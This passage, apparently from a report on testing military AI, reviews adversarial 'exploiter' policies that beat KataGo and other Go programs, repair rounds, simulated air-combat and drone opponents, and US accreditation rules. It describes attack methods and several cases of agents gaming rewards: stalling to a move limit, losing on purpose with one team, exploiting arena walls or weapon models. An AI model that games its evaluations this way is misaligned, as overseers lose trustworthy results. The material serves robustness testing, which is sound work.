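| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

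With only 50 games, the last figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 84 percent. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow to rely on in a timed game, let alone in combat. The exploiter's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but even far more search did not correct some mistakes. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had gone wrong with a million visits and gave it a billion, and it still chose a losing move every time. The exploiter also adapted to deeper search. KataGo made its decisive mistake about 8 moves before the capture in those games, compared with 6 when it searched less, so it had to look further ahead to avoid the mistake.

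Training the exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days on V100 processors, which Wang and colleagues put at 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to about 10 percent. An earlier version of the exploiter, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's training compute by the original estimate, already won 94 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

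The attack looks even smaller when measured in games. The exploiter played about 1 million, less than 2 percent of KataGo's 57 million, but the later games took more compute because KataGo searched deeply in them. For a military tester with a slow simulator, the number of games may be a tighter limit than compute. At one engagement per second, a million engagements would take almost twelve days.

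### A superhuman program's worst opponent is a novice

The exploiter is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, a Go server, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, after more than 2,300 games. The exploiter was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted the humans' moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much.

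The results form a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the exploiter. A tester who chose opponents by rating would have excluded the exploiter and missed the weakness. Ordinary use hadn't exposed it either. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it this way before.

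Simple scripts would not have been an adequate substitute for a trained opponent. Wang and colleagues wrote four, which played at random, along the edge of the board, in a spiral, or by mirroring KataGo's moves. The edge script did best, winning 45 percent of its games as white when KataGo used no search. None worked well once KataGo used four visits per move.

An enemy only needs to beat the system it faces, even if it fights badly in general. A commander might still dismiss such games as absurd because no trained enemy would fight like that. This objection has some force against the passing trick, which depends on how the computer counts the score, but much less against the cyclic attack, which removes KataGo's stones from the board. The requirement that opponents be admissible excludes aircraft that break the laws of physics, but it doesn't exclude a legal tactic just because it looks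 foolish.

These attacks look absurd enough that a person watching the game could often see the danger, which suggests human supervision as a safeguard. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill, stepping in without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, and they say an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually every time. In their definition, however, an all-knowing observer chooses the moment to step in. A real supervisor would have to recognize that moment unaided, and KataGo's own estimate would not have alerted them, because it showed a near-certain win almost until the end.

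### Attackers who can't query the system

The exploiter needed extensive access to KataGo. It trained on about a million games against a frozen copy and queried KataGo's network during both training and matches. An enemy is unlikely to have that access to a fielded military system unless it captures or steals a working copy. If the exploit worked only with that access, it would be weak evidence about the risk in combat.

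Wang and colleagues ran the same exploiter, with no further training, against two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, at settings they expected to be superhuman. The exploiter's search still predicted KataGo's moves, so its predictions were often wrong. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player of beginner strength should win none.

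In a stronger test, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the exploiter's game records and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, which was based on KataGo and not run by the team. Despite the small sample, a 95 percent confidence interval puts his win rate above 68 percent. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several top programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

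Full access was therefore needed only to find the weakness. Once someone had found it in an open-source program, a skilled person could learn it from records and use it against programs whose networks he had never queried. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately develop an attack on an open system and use it on a closed one.

How far this applies to military systems depends on why the attack transferred. The Go programs shared the game's rules and much of their training method, but an enemy building a stand-in for an autonomous aircraft would have to guess its sensors, reward and training simulator. Wang and colleagues also consider an attacker who learns to imitate the victim by watching it play. Others have done this in simpler settings with tens of millions of observed steps. Wang and colleagues expect Go to need more, and few enemies would observe a military system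 for that long.

The exploiters' success also depended partly on access during the match. Tseng and colleagues switched off search in three of their exploiters, which had won between 81 and 91 percent of games against defenders using 512 visits. Without search, the exploiters made no queries while playing and still won 13 to 29 percent. A tester can measure this dependence by running the same exploiter with and without live access and reporting both results.

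### Four versions of KataGo

Training may also be able to remove a weakness that it finds. KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried this from December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original exploiter's win rate dropped steadily, and by May 2023 the exploiter lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo using 32 visits.

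Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days against repaired versions. Its win rate recovered to 47 percent over 400 games at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring of stones, but with a slightly different set-up.

Wu added more positions as players found new variations, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the resulting versions. The table shows the most successful cyclic exploiter they report against each version at 4,096 visits. The computing share includes the earlier exploiters that each one descended from.

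| Version of KataGo | Training on cyclic positions | Exploiter's share of KataGo's computing | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 9% | 75% |

The last three rows show that a longer repair didn't make the attack fail. The rise across them doesn't mean that KataGo was getting weaker, because each exploiter had different training. Much deeper search didn't make the attack fail either, since the exploiter trained against the May 2024 version won 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits. That exploiter needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, less than 1 percent of what KataGo's own training had taken.

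Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. They trained another exploiter from an early copy that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, to encourage it to explore. It learned to make the December 2023 version give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and a dead group of the exploiter's stones comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. The exploiter won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but it did much worse against deeper search.

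The researchers had to close a loophole while training this exploiter. Their program stopped very long games at a fixed number of moves and scored the board as it stood. The exploiter learned to drag games out to that limit, and the researchers feared it would learn to stall in positions that looked won but weren't. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59 to 22 percent, and then penalizing them more than an ordinary loss cut it to zero. A combat simulation that stops after a set time has the same loophole. A simulated enemy could learn to be ahead when time runs out, even if its aircraft are about to run out of fuel.

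In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks. The cyclic exploiter, which had won 65 percent of games against the December version, won 3 percent against the May version. The stone-gift exploiter won none of its 200 games, down from 91 percent. The 75 percent in the last row of the table came from a new exploiter that Tseng and colleagues trained after that repair.

The researchers tested no version of KataGo newer than May 2024. That month the project began releasing larger and stronger networks, and testing them would have required changes to the researchers' software. Their results therefore don't establish how easily an exploiter would beat the KataGo of 2026. Each repair they examined stopped the exploiters Wu had trained against, but a new exploiter then beat the repaired system.

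### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repairs used a small share of hand-picked positions, so Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough method. They started with the 2022 KataGo and the original cyclic exploiter. In each round they trained KataGo further, with 18 percent of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself, then froze it and trained the exploiter further against it. The nine rounds used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo and 5,114 to train the exploiter, so finding each new weakness took far more computation than fixing it.

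The defence worked against the opponents it had seen. Each improved version quickly learned to win over 95 percent of games against the latest exploiter at 256 visits, but rarely all of them. With 16 visits or more it could usually beat the earlier exploiters too, and the final system beat all of them. In ordinary play, the final system was modestly weaker than the 2022 KataGo, which won 66 percent of their games at 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

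The researchers then attacked the final system with a ninth exploiter in the series, which won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. They also trained a fresh exploiter from the early copy that had not learned the cyclic attack, without letting it play any of the intermediate versions. It found a cyclic attack of its own and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, where the final system is still superhuman, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

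The fresh exploiter used less than 5 percent as much computing as the final system, counting the training of all the earlier exploiters that the defence depended on. The share is about 6 percent if we count only the computing that went into the Go program itself. After 500 GPU-days, the fresh exploiter was winning over 60 percent of games at 256 visits, and it reached that level sooner than the original exploiter had against the unrepaired KataGo. So nine rounds of repair hadn't made the system take longer to exploit at low search.

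The repair did seem to help at deeper search. The fresh exploiter's progress stalled, as did that of a second exploiter, which started from the original cyclic exploiter and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but 5 percent at 4,096. The researchers can't rule out a later breakthrough, because the original exploiter made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

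For a military system, the equivalent question is how much computing it can do in the time it has to decide. If a tester ran the system on a large computer with unlimited time per decision, the test could produce the equivalent of the 4 percent result, even though the system will fight under the conditions that produced the 81 percent result.

### A test set made of past exploiters

Testing the final system against only the original exploiter and its eight successors would have given a misleading result. The system would have lost only a few percent of its games, even though researchers had trained all nine opponents to beat a superhuman program. The fresh exploiter won 81 percent of its games against the same system.

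One reason is that the system had trained against exactly these opponents, so the test would have confirmed only that the training worked, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. But using other exploiters from the same series would not have been enough, because each started from the one before and all capture a ring. They differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who could stop one of them could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo's network didn't generalise in that way. A tester who grouped the exploits by what people consider the same tactic would have put them all in one category and marked it as covered.

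The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, so those versions appeared robust. Tseng and colleagues think these three exploiters probably got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little. The ninth exploiter later beat every version, including those three. If the project had stopped after round eight, the defence would have appeared to work against the last exploiter.

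Newer exploiters generally beat older versions of the system too, so a saved collection of past exploiters can show whether an old weakness has returned after a change. Past exploiters are also good starting points for new searches, as another experiment by Tseng and colleagues shows.

Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that the network used a local rule to judge whether groups were safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

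The original cyclic exploiter, which had never played this program, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. A tester might well have passed the program on that result. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the exploiter won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. That was a lot of compute compared with the 563 GPU-days used to train the program itself. But it shows that an old exploiter's score can be a poor estimate of how well the same kind of attack could do after further training. Testers should follow up on even a few wins by an opponent that generally plays badly.

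In the same experiment, the transformer program became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original exploiter as it trained. A convolutional program that the researchers trained for comparison behaved the same way. A rise in average score from one version to the next would therefore not be enough to show a military developer that the worst case was improving too.

### Would training against a population have helped?

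Since the type of network isn't the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself may never meet a ring attack, because its opponent never tries one. Both KataGo studies suggest PSRO as a possible remedy, and Wang and colleagues also name AlphaStar's league, but neither team trained a Go program with either method. The declining success of AlphaStar's exploiters doesn't settle whether such training works, because each exploiter had only a limited number of training steps.

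Population training also has trouble when the opponent's equipment varies. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared self-play, fictitious play and double oracle, the algorithm that PSRO generalises, in the official tournament format of Pokémon. Each player brings a team of six creatures and chooses four for the battle, and both then give orders at the same time. The creatures' abilities, moves and statistics can differ, and the researchers estimate that there are about 10¹³⁹ possible teams. They gave each method the same number of training teams and the same amount of play, and also tried starting each from a network that imitated human players.

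When an agent trained and played with a single team, these methods were good enough to beat a professional. Performance fell as the researchers added teams, and even the method that had done best with one team struggled. A military system faces a milder version of this problem, because an enemy can change its missiles, jammers and numbers as well as its tactics. Testing against a league whose members all fly the same aircraft would provide little evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy with a different one, however varied the league's tactics are.

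Angliss and colleagues also found a problem that matters whenever the two sides have different equipment. When they excluded games in which both sides had the same team, an agent could learn to lose on purpose with one team and exploit the match-up with the other. The total reward looked fine, but the agent was a useless opponent with the losing team. A developer who trains one policy to fly both the interceptors and the bombers should therefore check each side's performance against outside opponents.

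### What carries over to combat

These attacks could be easier in Go than in combat because Go has no hidden information and no chance. An exploiter can prepare a trap over a hundred moves, knowing that nothing hidden or random will disrupt it. In combat, missiles miss, sensors fail and aircraft run out of fuel, any of which could spoil a long preparation. The attacks also depend on board size, as the original cyclic exploiter won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

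Other differences suggest that a combat system would be harder to defend than a Go program. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be a favourable case for defence. An opponent has a limited set of legal moves each turn, the program is far better than any human, and it has spent its whole training playing against an adversary. A combat system has none of these advantages to the same degree. Its enemy has many more possible actions, and the simulator in which it learned only approximates the world in which it will fight. The 2020 robot experiments also show that the weakness isn't limited to board games, although those robots were poor performers.

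The win rates from Go therefore can't be used to predict results for aircraft. But they are evidence against assuming that a system is hard to exploit because it beats every available opponent by a wide margin. That assumption failed for a Go program whose margin was much larger than any military system is likely to have.

Both studies also attacked frozen systems. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the system while an attacker is still learning to beat it. These might defeat an exploiter that needs hundreds of thousands of games against a fixed target. But updating changes the system, so evidence from earlier tests would apply to it only in part.

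The most important question for a test programme is how fast the computing needed to exploit a system grows as the system trains more. Wang and colleagues found that the repaired KataGo took more computing to exploit than the original for the same win rate, and they think it plausible that much more of this training could make exploitation impractical. Neither study measured this growth over a range of computing budgets. If it is fast, a few more rounds of attack and repair could put the remaining weaknesses beyond a realistic enemy's reach, but if it is slow, an enemy with a small fraction of the developer's computing could keep finding new ones.

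## Which learned opponents have military simulators used, and how varied were they?

Few people can download a military agent and attack a frozen copy of it, as anyone can with KataGo, and the public record on learned military opponents is much smaller. It covers simulated dogfights, drone interception, electronic warfare and a small wargame. Most of these projects trained opponents to strengthen their own agents, not to measure how badly those agents could lose.

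### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the contest from the side of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator. Eight teams wrote agents that each flew one simulated fighter against another. APL also built opponents for them, at four levels of complexity:

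- "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed.
- "Rosie" made small changes of altitude and speed on a timer.
- "BUD FSM" recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. An agent of this type might slow down sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy overshot.
- "AlphaMav0" learned through self-play without human examples, and APL used it to simulate an expert pilot.

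AlphaMav0 was therefore the only learned opponent among the four. It practised against saved versions of itself, and the training program usually picked those with higher Elo ratings. DeMay and colleagues say this gave the agent diverse opponents of similar skill, but choosing by skill tends to leave out weak specialists like KataGo's exploiter. All the saved versions also came from one line of training.

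APL gave the teams its opponents before the first event and kept updating those opponents. The teams then faced the same family of agents in the first two scored events, so a good score might show only that training against those agents had worked.

In May and August 2020 the teams' agents also fought each other. These rounds probably had the most varied opponents of the contest, because eight developers had built them independently, with methods ranging from pure machine learning to hand-written expert systems. But the agents all used the same simulator, and every team had been able to practise against APL's agents.

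Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its agent then won 5–0 against a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew with a virtual reality headset. It won mostly with accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first met. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions were unrealistic, including the agents' perfect information about the state of the fight. APL designed the pilot's display to show the same information the agent had, but the pilot had to read it while flying.

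By the formula given earlier for failed searches, five losses in a row are compatible with a pilot who would win up to 45 percent of such engagements. The formula assumes that the pilot doesn't improve, but he may have, since he survived the early passes of the fifth engagement by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the fight. DeMay and colleagues describe no attempt to train a new opponent against a frozen copy of Heron's agent.

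The trials were preparation for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. DARPA announced in 2024 that AI agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Such flights can show whether behaviour learned in a simulator carries over to real aircraft and sensors, but they can't replace a search for weaknesses, because training an exploiter takes more engagements than any flight programme could fly.

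### Air-combat leagues made of one project's own policies

Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, have published two studies of fights between teams of aircraft. In both, low-level policies fly the aircraft, and a commander policy chooses which one each aircraft uses at any moment.

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) used a simple two-dimensional simulator to train a fight policy against five levels of opponent: stationary aircraft, aircraft that moved at random, a rule-based script, the version of the policy that had learned to beat the script, and a mixture of the earlier versions. They also trained an escape policy, and then trained the commander against aircraft that chose to fight about three times in four and to escape otherwise,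 regardless of the situation.

The best commander won 63.7 percent of three-against-three fights and lost 16.2 percent. When the researchers set the enemy to fight all the time, the commander won only about half and lost more often. The enemy had no new tactics, so the difference came only from how often it used each of its old ones.

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, moved to a realistic three-dimensional flight model with F-16 and A-4 aircraft. They trained three low-level policies for each aircraft type, one to attack, one to get into position behind the enemy, and one to keep its distance. In what they call league play, each policy trained against opponents drawn at random from the policies from the preceding self-play stage, without the exploiters that AlphaStar's league included.

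The commander trained against a fixed mix in which the enemy attacked 40 percent of the time, manoeuvred for position 40 percent and defended 20 percent. The researchers tested it against a more aggressive mix of the same three policies (70/20/10). The commander won 90 percent of three-against-three fights and 83 percent of ten-against-ten fights.

These results show that the commander can cope with a change in proportions, but not whether it can cope with new tactics, because the test had no fourth policy. The enemy also had no commander that could learn when to attack. It chose at fixed odds, so it couldn't save its attacks for moments when they would work.

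The researchers do not report training an enemy commander against the frozen one, although such a commander would have been an obvious exploiter and they already had the means to train one. Each of their commanders took up to 30 hours to train on a 32-core computer, so even ten attempts with different random seeds would have taken less than two weeks on that machine.

### Drones that learn to dodge a net

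Gavin and Bronz (2026) used a wider range of opponents in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulation, three drones carrying nets have ten seconds to catch a fourth, the evader. Each side trained against a growing pool of frozen past versions of the other, with prioritised sampling like AlphaStar's.

They also trained simpler versions of each side for comparison and ran 10,000 episodes for every pairing. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the pursuers caught the evader. The "basic controls" evader chose only its velocity, while the last evader controlled its thrust and rotation directly.

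| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against a script | Evader from self-play | Evader from a pool, basic controls | Evader from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted evader | 65.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| The latest learned evader | 69.3 | 62.5 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 22.5 |
| A pool of learned evaders | 88.1 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 76.9 | 88.4 |

A test with only the scripted evader would have shown little difference between the first two groups of pursuers, which caught it 65 and 69 percent of the time. But the first group almost never caught the evader from the pool, which Gavin and Bronz attribute to overfitting to the scripted evader. The result supports testing with several learned opponents, since the same pursuers' catch rates ranged from 3.5 to 43.9 percent across the four learned evaders.

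The third group did well against every evader, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because these pursuers had trained against earlier versions of the strongest evader, which appears to come from the same training run. Nobody trained a new evader against the finished pursuers. Doing so would probably have taken less than a working day, since the whole run for both sides took about five and a half hours on one desktop computer.

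The lowest catch rate in the third row, 76.9 percent, is low because the evader crashed on its own in 14.3 percent of those episodes, and the researchers didn't count those crashes as catches. A tester who chose the "worst" opponent by catch rate would have chosen one that often destroyed itself.

### Opponents for training, wargames and crew assistants

Military training simulators have been slower to adopt learned opponents. Van Oijen and Toubman (2021) surveyed the websites of simulation packages for *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* and found no mention of machine learning on any of them. They think this is why so many researchers build their own simulated worlds, and they note that agents trained in one don't transfer easily to another. A tester may therefore be unable to reuse another project's opponents.

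In *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments*, Ganger and Leal (2022) built one of these worlds at the defence company General Dynamics. On a small grid, each side tries to pass more intelligence to a target than the other does, and can jam the other's channels. They trained three agents by self-play, using the method behind AlphaZero, and wrote one scripted opponent that only ever sent the two pieces of intelligence its aircraft started with.

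All three agents learned to beat the script almost every time, but the third lost all 40 of its games against the other two. Ganger and Leal had warned that a high win rate against the script doesn't imply a strong strategy, and here the win rates did not distinguish the best agents from the worst. The three agents also shared a training method and a scenario, so they differed only by chance.

Ballard (2022), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, came closer to training an exploiter in *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning*. Ballard first trained a blue team to defeat a stationary enemy on an open battlefield, then trained a red team to defeat that blue team. Ballard then changed blue's strategy, had the two fight again, and recorded how long red took to train and how often it won after the change.

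Ballard compared three learning algorithms and found no significant difference in average training time, but the choice of algorithm significantly affected how well red did against the changed blue team. A tester who plans to reuse an exploiter on later versions of a system therefore can't judge it only by how quickly it learned to beat the current one. The blue team was a weak target, though, since it had learned only to fight an enemy that didn't move.

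A US Army project that began in 2025 at the University of Central Florida and the University of Toledo aims to address the same gap. According to the Automotive Research Center's *A3GENT* page, current simulators rely mainly on scripted, predictable enemy forces, and AI crew members tested against them may prove brittle in the field. The project aims to build enemies that learn good tactics and generate new ones, so that the AI crew members don't overfit to particular strategies. One of its 2026 papers refers in its title to Stackelberg equilibria, which describe games where one side commits to a strategy and the other then responds. An exploiter likewise responds to a system that is already fixed. The page lists the papers but gives no results, and it sets no target for how varied the enemies should be.

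The training industry has also shown interest in learned opponents. *From scripted to adaptive* (2026), a session on 16 April 2026 at the military simulation event ITEC, advertised self-learning enemy forces for existing simulators. The announcement does not name a system or report any tests.

### Who attacked the finished system?

Most of these populations are less varied than you would expect from the number of policies. In the table, opponents count as separate kinds only if they had different goals, controls or training methods, so saved copies from one training run count as one kind.

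| Work | Learned opponents | Scripted or fixed opponents | New opponent trained against the frozen final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMay and colleagues | One self-play line, plus the other teams' agents | Three levels | None reported |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, 2D study | Fight and escape policies | Three levels | None reported for the commander |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, 3D study | Attack, position and defend policies | Two levels | None reported |
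| Gavin and Bronz | Four evaders | One evader | None reported |
| Ganger and Leal | Three runs of one method | One | None reported |
| Ballard | One red team per experiment | A stationary enemy | Yes, against a simple blue team |

The two-dimensional study took one step in this direction by training its escape policy against the finished fight policy. The escape policy got away in more than half of the fights with up to three aircraft a side. But it was rewarded only for surviving, so its training didn't search for ways to beat the fight policy.

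None of these accounts gives an exploitability figure for a military agent, though classified programmes or open studies outside this group may have measured it. Computing demands alone can't explain the omission, because the air-combat and drone projects had already used ordinary computers to train the kind of opponent that measuring exploitability requires. Those projects were meant to compare training methods, which requires a common set of opponents more than the worst possible opponent for each agent.

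### A new tactic or a flaw in the simulator?

A tester who trains an exploiter has to find out why it wins, because a combat simulator only approximates aircraft, weapons and sensors, and an exploiter gets the same reward for using an error in the approximation as for using a good tactic.

During training in the drone project, the evader learned to fly close to the walls of the simulated arena, which the pursuers avoided because they were penalised for leaving it. Gavin and Bronz responded by penalising the evader for approaching the walls, which confined it to a smaller space in the middle. The pursuers then learned to push the evader towards the edge of that space and catch it when it wouldn't cross. Both sides' tactics depended on a boundary that would not exist over an open field.

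The walls may also have affected the most striking result in the table of catch rates. When the pursuers trained on a script faced the strongest evader, they caught it in 3.5 percent of episodes, and it stayed free for the full ten seconds in only 11.9 percent. In 84.3 percent, a pursuer crashed. The crash figure appears to combine hitting the ground, colliding with another pursuer and leaving the arena. The first two would also be failures in the real world, but a drone that flew too far over a field could turn round and come back.

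A tester could separate these explanations in four steps:

1. Record the cause of every crash. If most pursuers hit the ground or each other, the walls aren't the main problem.
2. Run the same frozen policies in a much larger arena. If the pursuers now catch the evader often, its earlier wins depended on the walls.
3. Run the pursuers against the scripted evader in the larger arena too. If they also do badly there, the new distances have confused them, and step 2 shows nothing about the evader's tactic.
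4. Train a new evader in the larger arena with the same search budget, since the old one may have failed only because it had adapted to the small arena.

Suppose the catch rate rose from 3.5 to 60 percent in step 2 and fell to 10 percent in step 4. The original evader would have won mainly through a flaw in the simulation, but the pursuers would also have a real weakness that the flaw had hidden. An exploiter uses the first way to win that it finds, so a tester who stopped after dismissing the walls as a simulation flaw would have missed the weakness.

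Some boundaries are legitimate. If the law confined the interceptors to a marked zone around an airport, an evader that stayed near the zone's edge would be using a real constraint. The tester has to use the rules of the actual mission to decide whether a boundary is legitimate, as with any question about whether an opponent is admissible.

Weapon models can mislead in a similar way. In the three-dimensional air-combat simulator, an aircraft inside the enemy's cannon zone has an 80 percent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. The zone is 8 degrees wide and reaches 3.5 kilometres, so its far end is almost 500 metres across. If each step lasts 0.01 seconds, as in the flight model, an aircraft that spends three steps in the zone has a more than 99 percent chance of being destroyed. A real F-16's cannon fires about 100 rounds a second, so it would fire about three rounds into the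 zone in that time.

An exploiter could learn to sweep its nose quickly past the system's aircraft and win without holding an aim. Selmonaj and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and they reward positions behind the enemy, which discourages it. A tester could check for it by replaying the winning engagements with a model that tracks individual rounds. If the kills disappear, the exploiter was exploiting the weapon model.

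That finding would also cast doubt on the system's victories, because the system trained with the same cannon. Heron's accurate gun attacks raise a similar question, since they may have depended on perfect information about the enemy's position. A tester who finds a flaw should therefore remove it, then repeat the system's earlier tests as well as the attack, because the system's good scores may depend on the same error.

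Simulator speed can also create flaws. Training needs so many engagements that developers run the simulation faster than real time, and van Oijen and Toubman found that this makes some military simulators inaccurate. A tester can check a suspicious win by replaying it at normal speed. This takes only a few engagements, but it can't detect errors that are present at every speed.

Sometimes a win involves both a simulator error and a real fault in the losing policy. In the two-dimensional air-combat study, aircraft under the fight policy occasionally fled and left the map, for example when they greatly outnumbered the enemy. The simulator unrealistically treats aircraft that hit the edge of the map as destroyed. But fleeing a fight they should win is a real fault, and an enemy who learned to trigger it could drive off a larger force without firing. If the tester removed these episodes as simulator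 errors, the developer would never learn about the fault.

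## What do current accreditation rules ask of simulated opponents?

The US Department of Defense normally counts simulated results in an operational test only after someone has accredited the simulation, so a tester who has found an admissible opponent that beats the system still needs approval to use it. The department's rules require evidence that a simulated enemy represents a real one accurately enough for a stated purpose. None of them requires evidence that a set of opponents includes one that would beat the system, though several allow a tester to ask for that evidence.

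Three Department of Defense documents matter most. Instruction 5000.61 (September 2024) sets policy for all of the department's simulations. Manual 5000.102 (December 2024) covers simulations that replace live data in operational testing and in live fire testing, which examines how lethal a system is and how well it survives attack. It explicitly includes threat models. Manual 5000.101, issued the same day, covers tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

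The published texts of all three have no change notice, and later sources present two of them as current. CSIAC (2025), an information centre that the Department sponsors, presented Manual 5000.101 as policy in a webinar. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that September, refers testers to Instruction 5000.61. These sources don't show that the rules were unchanged a year later. The Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, is still issuing test manuals. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported one on cyber testing in March. A programme should therefore check for newer versions before relying on the 2024 texts.

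### Who accredits, and for what use

For an operational test, the accrediting body is the operational test agency, which tests a service's new systems under realistic conditions. Under Manual 5000.102, the process has four steps:

1. The agency writes an accreditation plan at the start. It sets the criteria the simulation has to meet, including how much uncertainty is acceptable.
2. The simulation's manager plans how to verify and validate it. The plan names the outputs to compare with live data, the range of conditions to try and the live data to collect.
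3. The manager carries out the comparison and reports the simulation's capabilities, limitations, assumptions and uncertainty.
4. The agency decides whether to accredit the simulation. It has to do so before the runs for record, which are the runs whose results count in the evaluation. For programmes under special oversight, only the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can waive this.

An accreditation covers one intended use. The Department of Defense defines an intended use as a detailed statement of the problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the model and what kind of output it will produce. If a service has accredited a simulated bomber for comparing two radars, a tester would therefore need a new accreditation decision before using it to estimate how often interceptors lose.

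Responsibility for simulated enemies is divided among several bodies.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does the model represent a foreign force accurately? | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Is the simulation acceptable for the operational test? | Operational test agency |
| Is it acceptable for live fire testing? | Live fire test organisation |
| Is the simulation strategy acceptable, for a programme under special oversight? | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
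| Do the opponents include one that would beat the system? | Nobody by name |

The Director is the natural candidate for the last row, since that office already has to evaluate whether tests are adequate, whereas the Defense Intelligence Agency judges only whether each enemy model is accurate.

### How testers validate a simulated enemy

Validation compares a model with a referent, which the Department of Defense defines as a codified body of knowledge about the thing the model represents. For a simulated enemy bomber, the referent might contain measured speeds, estimates of its radar signature, written doctrine and recordings of exercises. The tester chooses outputs to compare, such as the distance at which the bomber releases its missiles, and runs the simulation under the recorded conditions. If real bombers released at 80 kilometres on average and the simulated ones at 78, the tester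 must judge whether the difference matters for the intended use.

The Department of Defense allows testers who are short of data to break a model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. A learned opponent divides naturally into an airframe, sensors, weapons and a policy. The first three obey physics, and the department accepts physical law as a basis for extrapolating to conditions without live data if testers quantify the uncertainty. For example, measurements at 8 and 10 kilometres of altitude can support a prediction at 11. Testers can't extrapolate the policy this way, because no physical law predicts which tactic an enemy commander will choose.

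The tester has to rely on weaker evidence for the policy. The manual suggests alternatives such as sensitivity analysis, comparison with more detailed models and expert review, and it warns that missing live data may prevent accreditation. Data on enemy tactics are especially scarce. DoD acknowledges that information on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict is unavailable, and that adversaries conceal their plans and mislead observers.

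The ban on validating a model with its own training data also applies to learned opponents. If a developer trained the bomber to imitate recorded raids, the tester has to validate it against other recordings. A good match would then show that the bomber had learned more than the particular raids it was trained on, but all the recordings might still come from the same force in the same years.

### Why a perfect match can miss the tactic that matters

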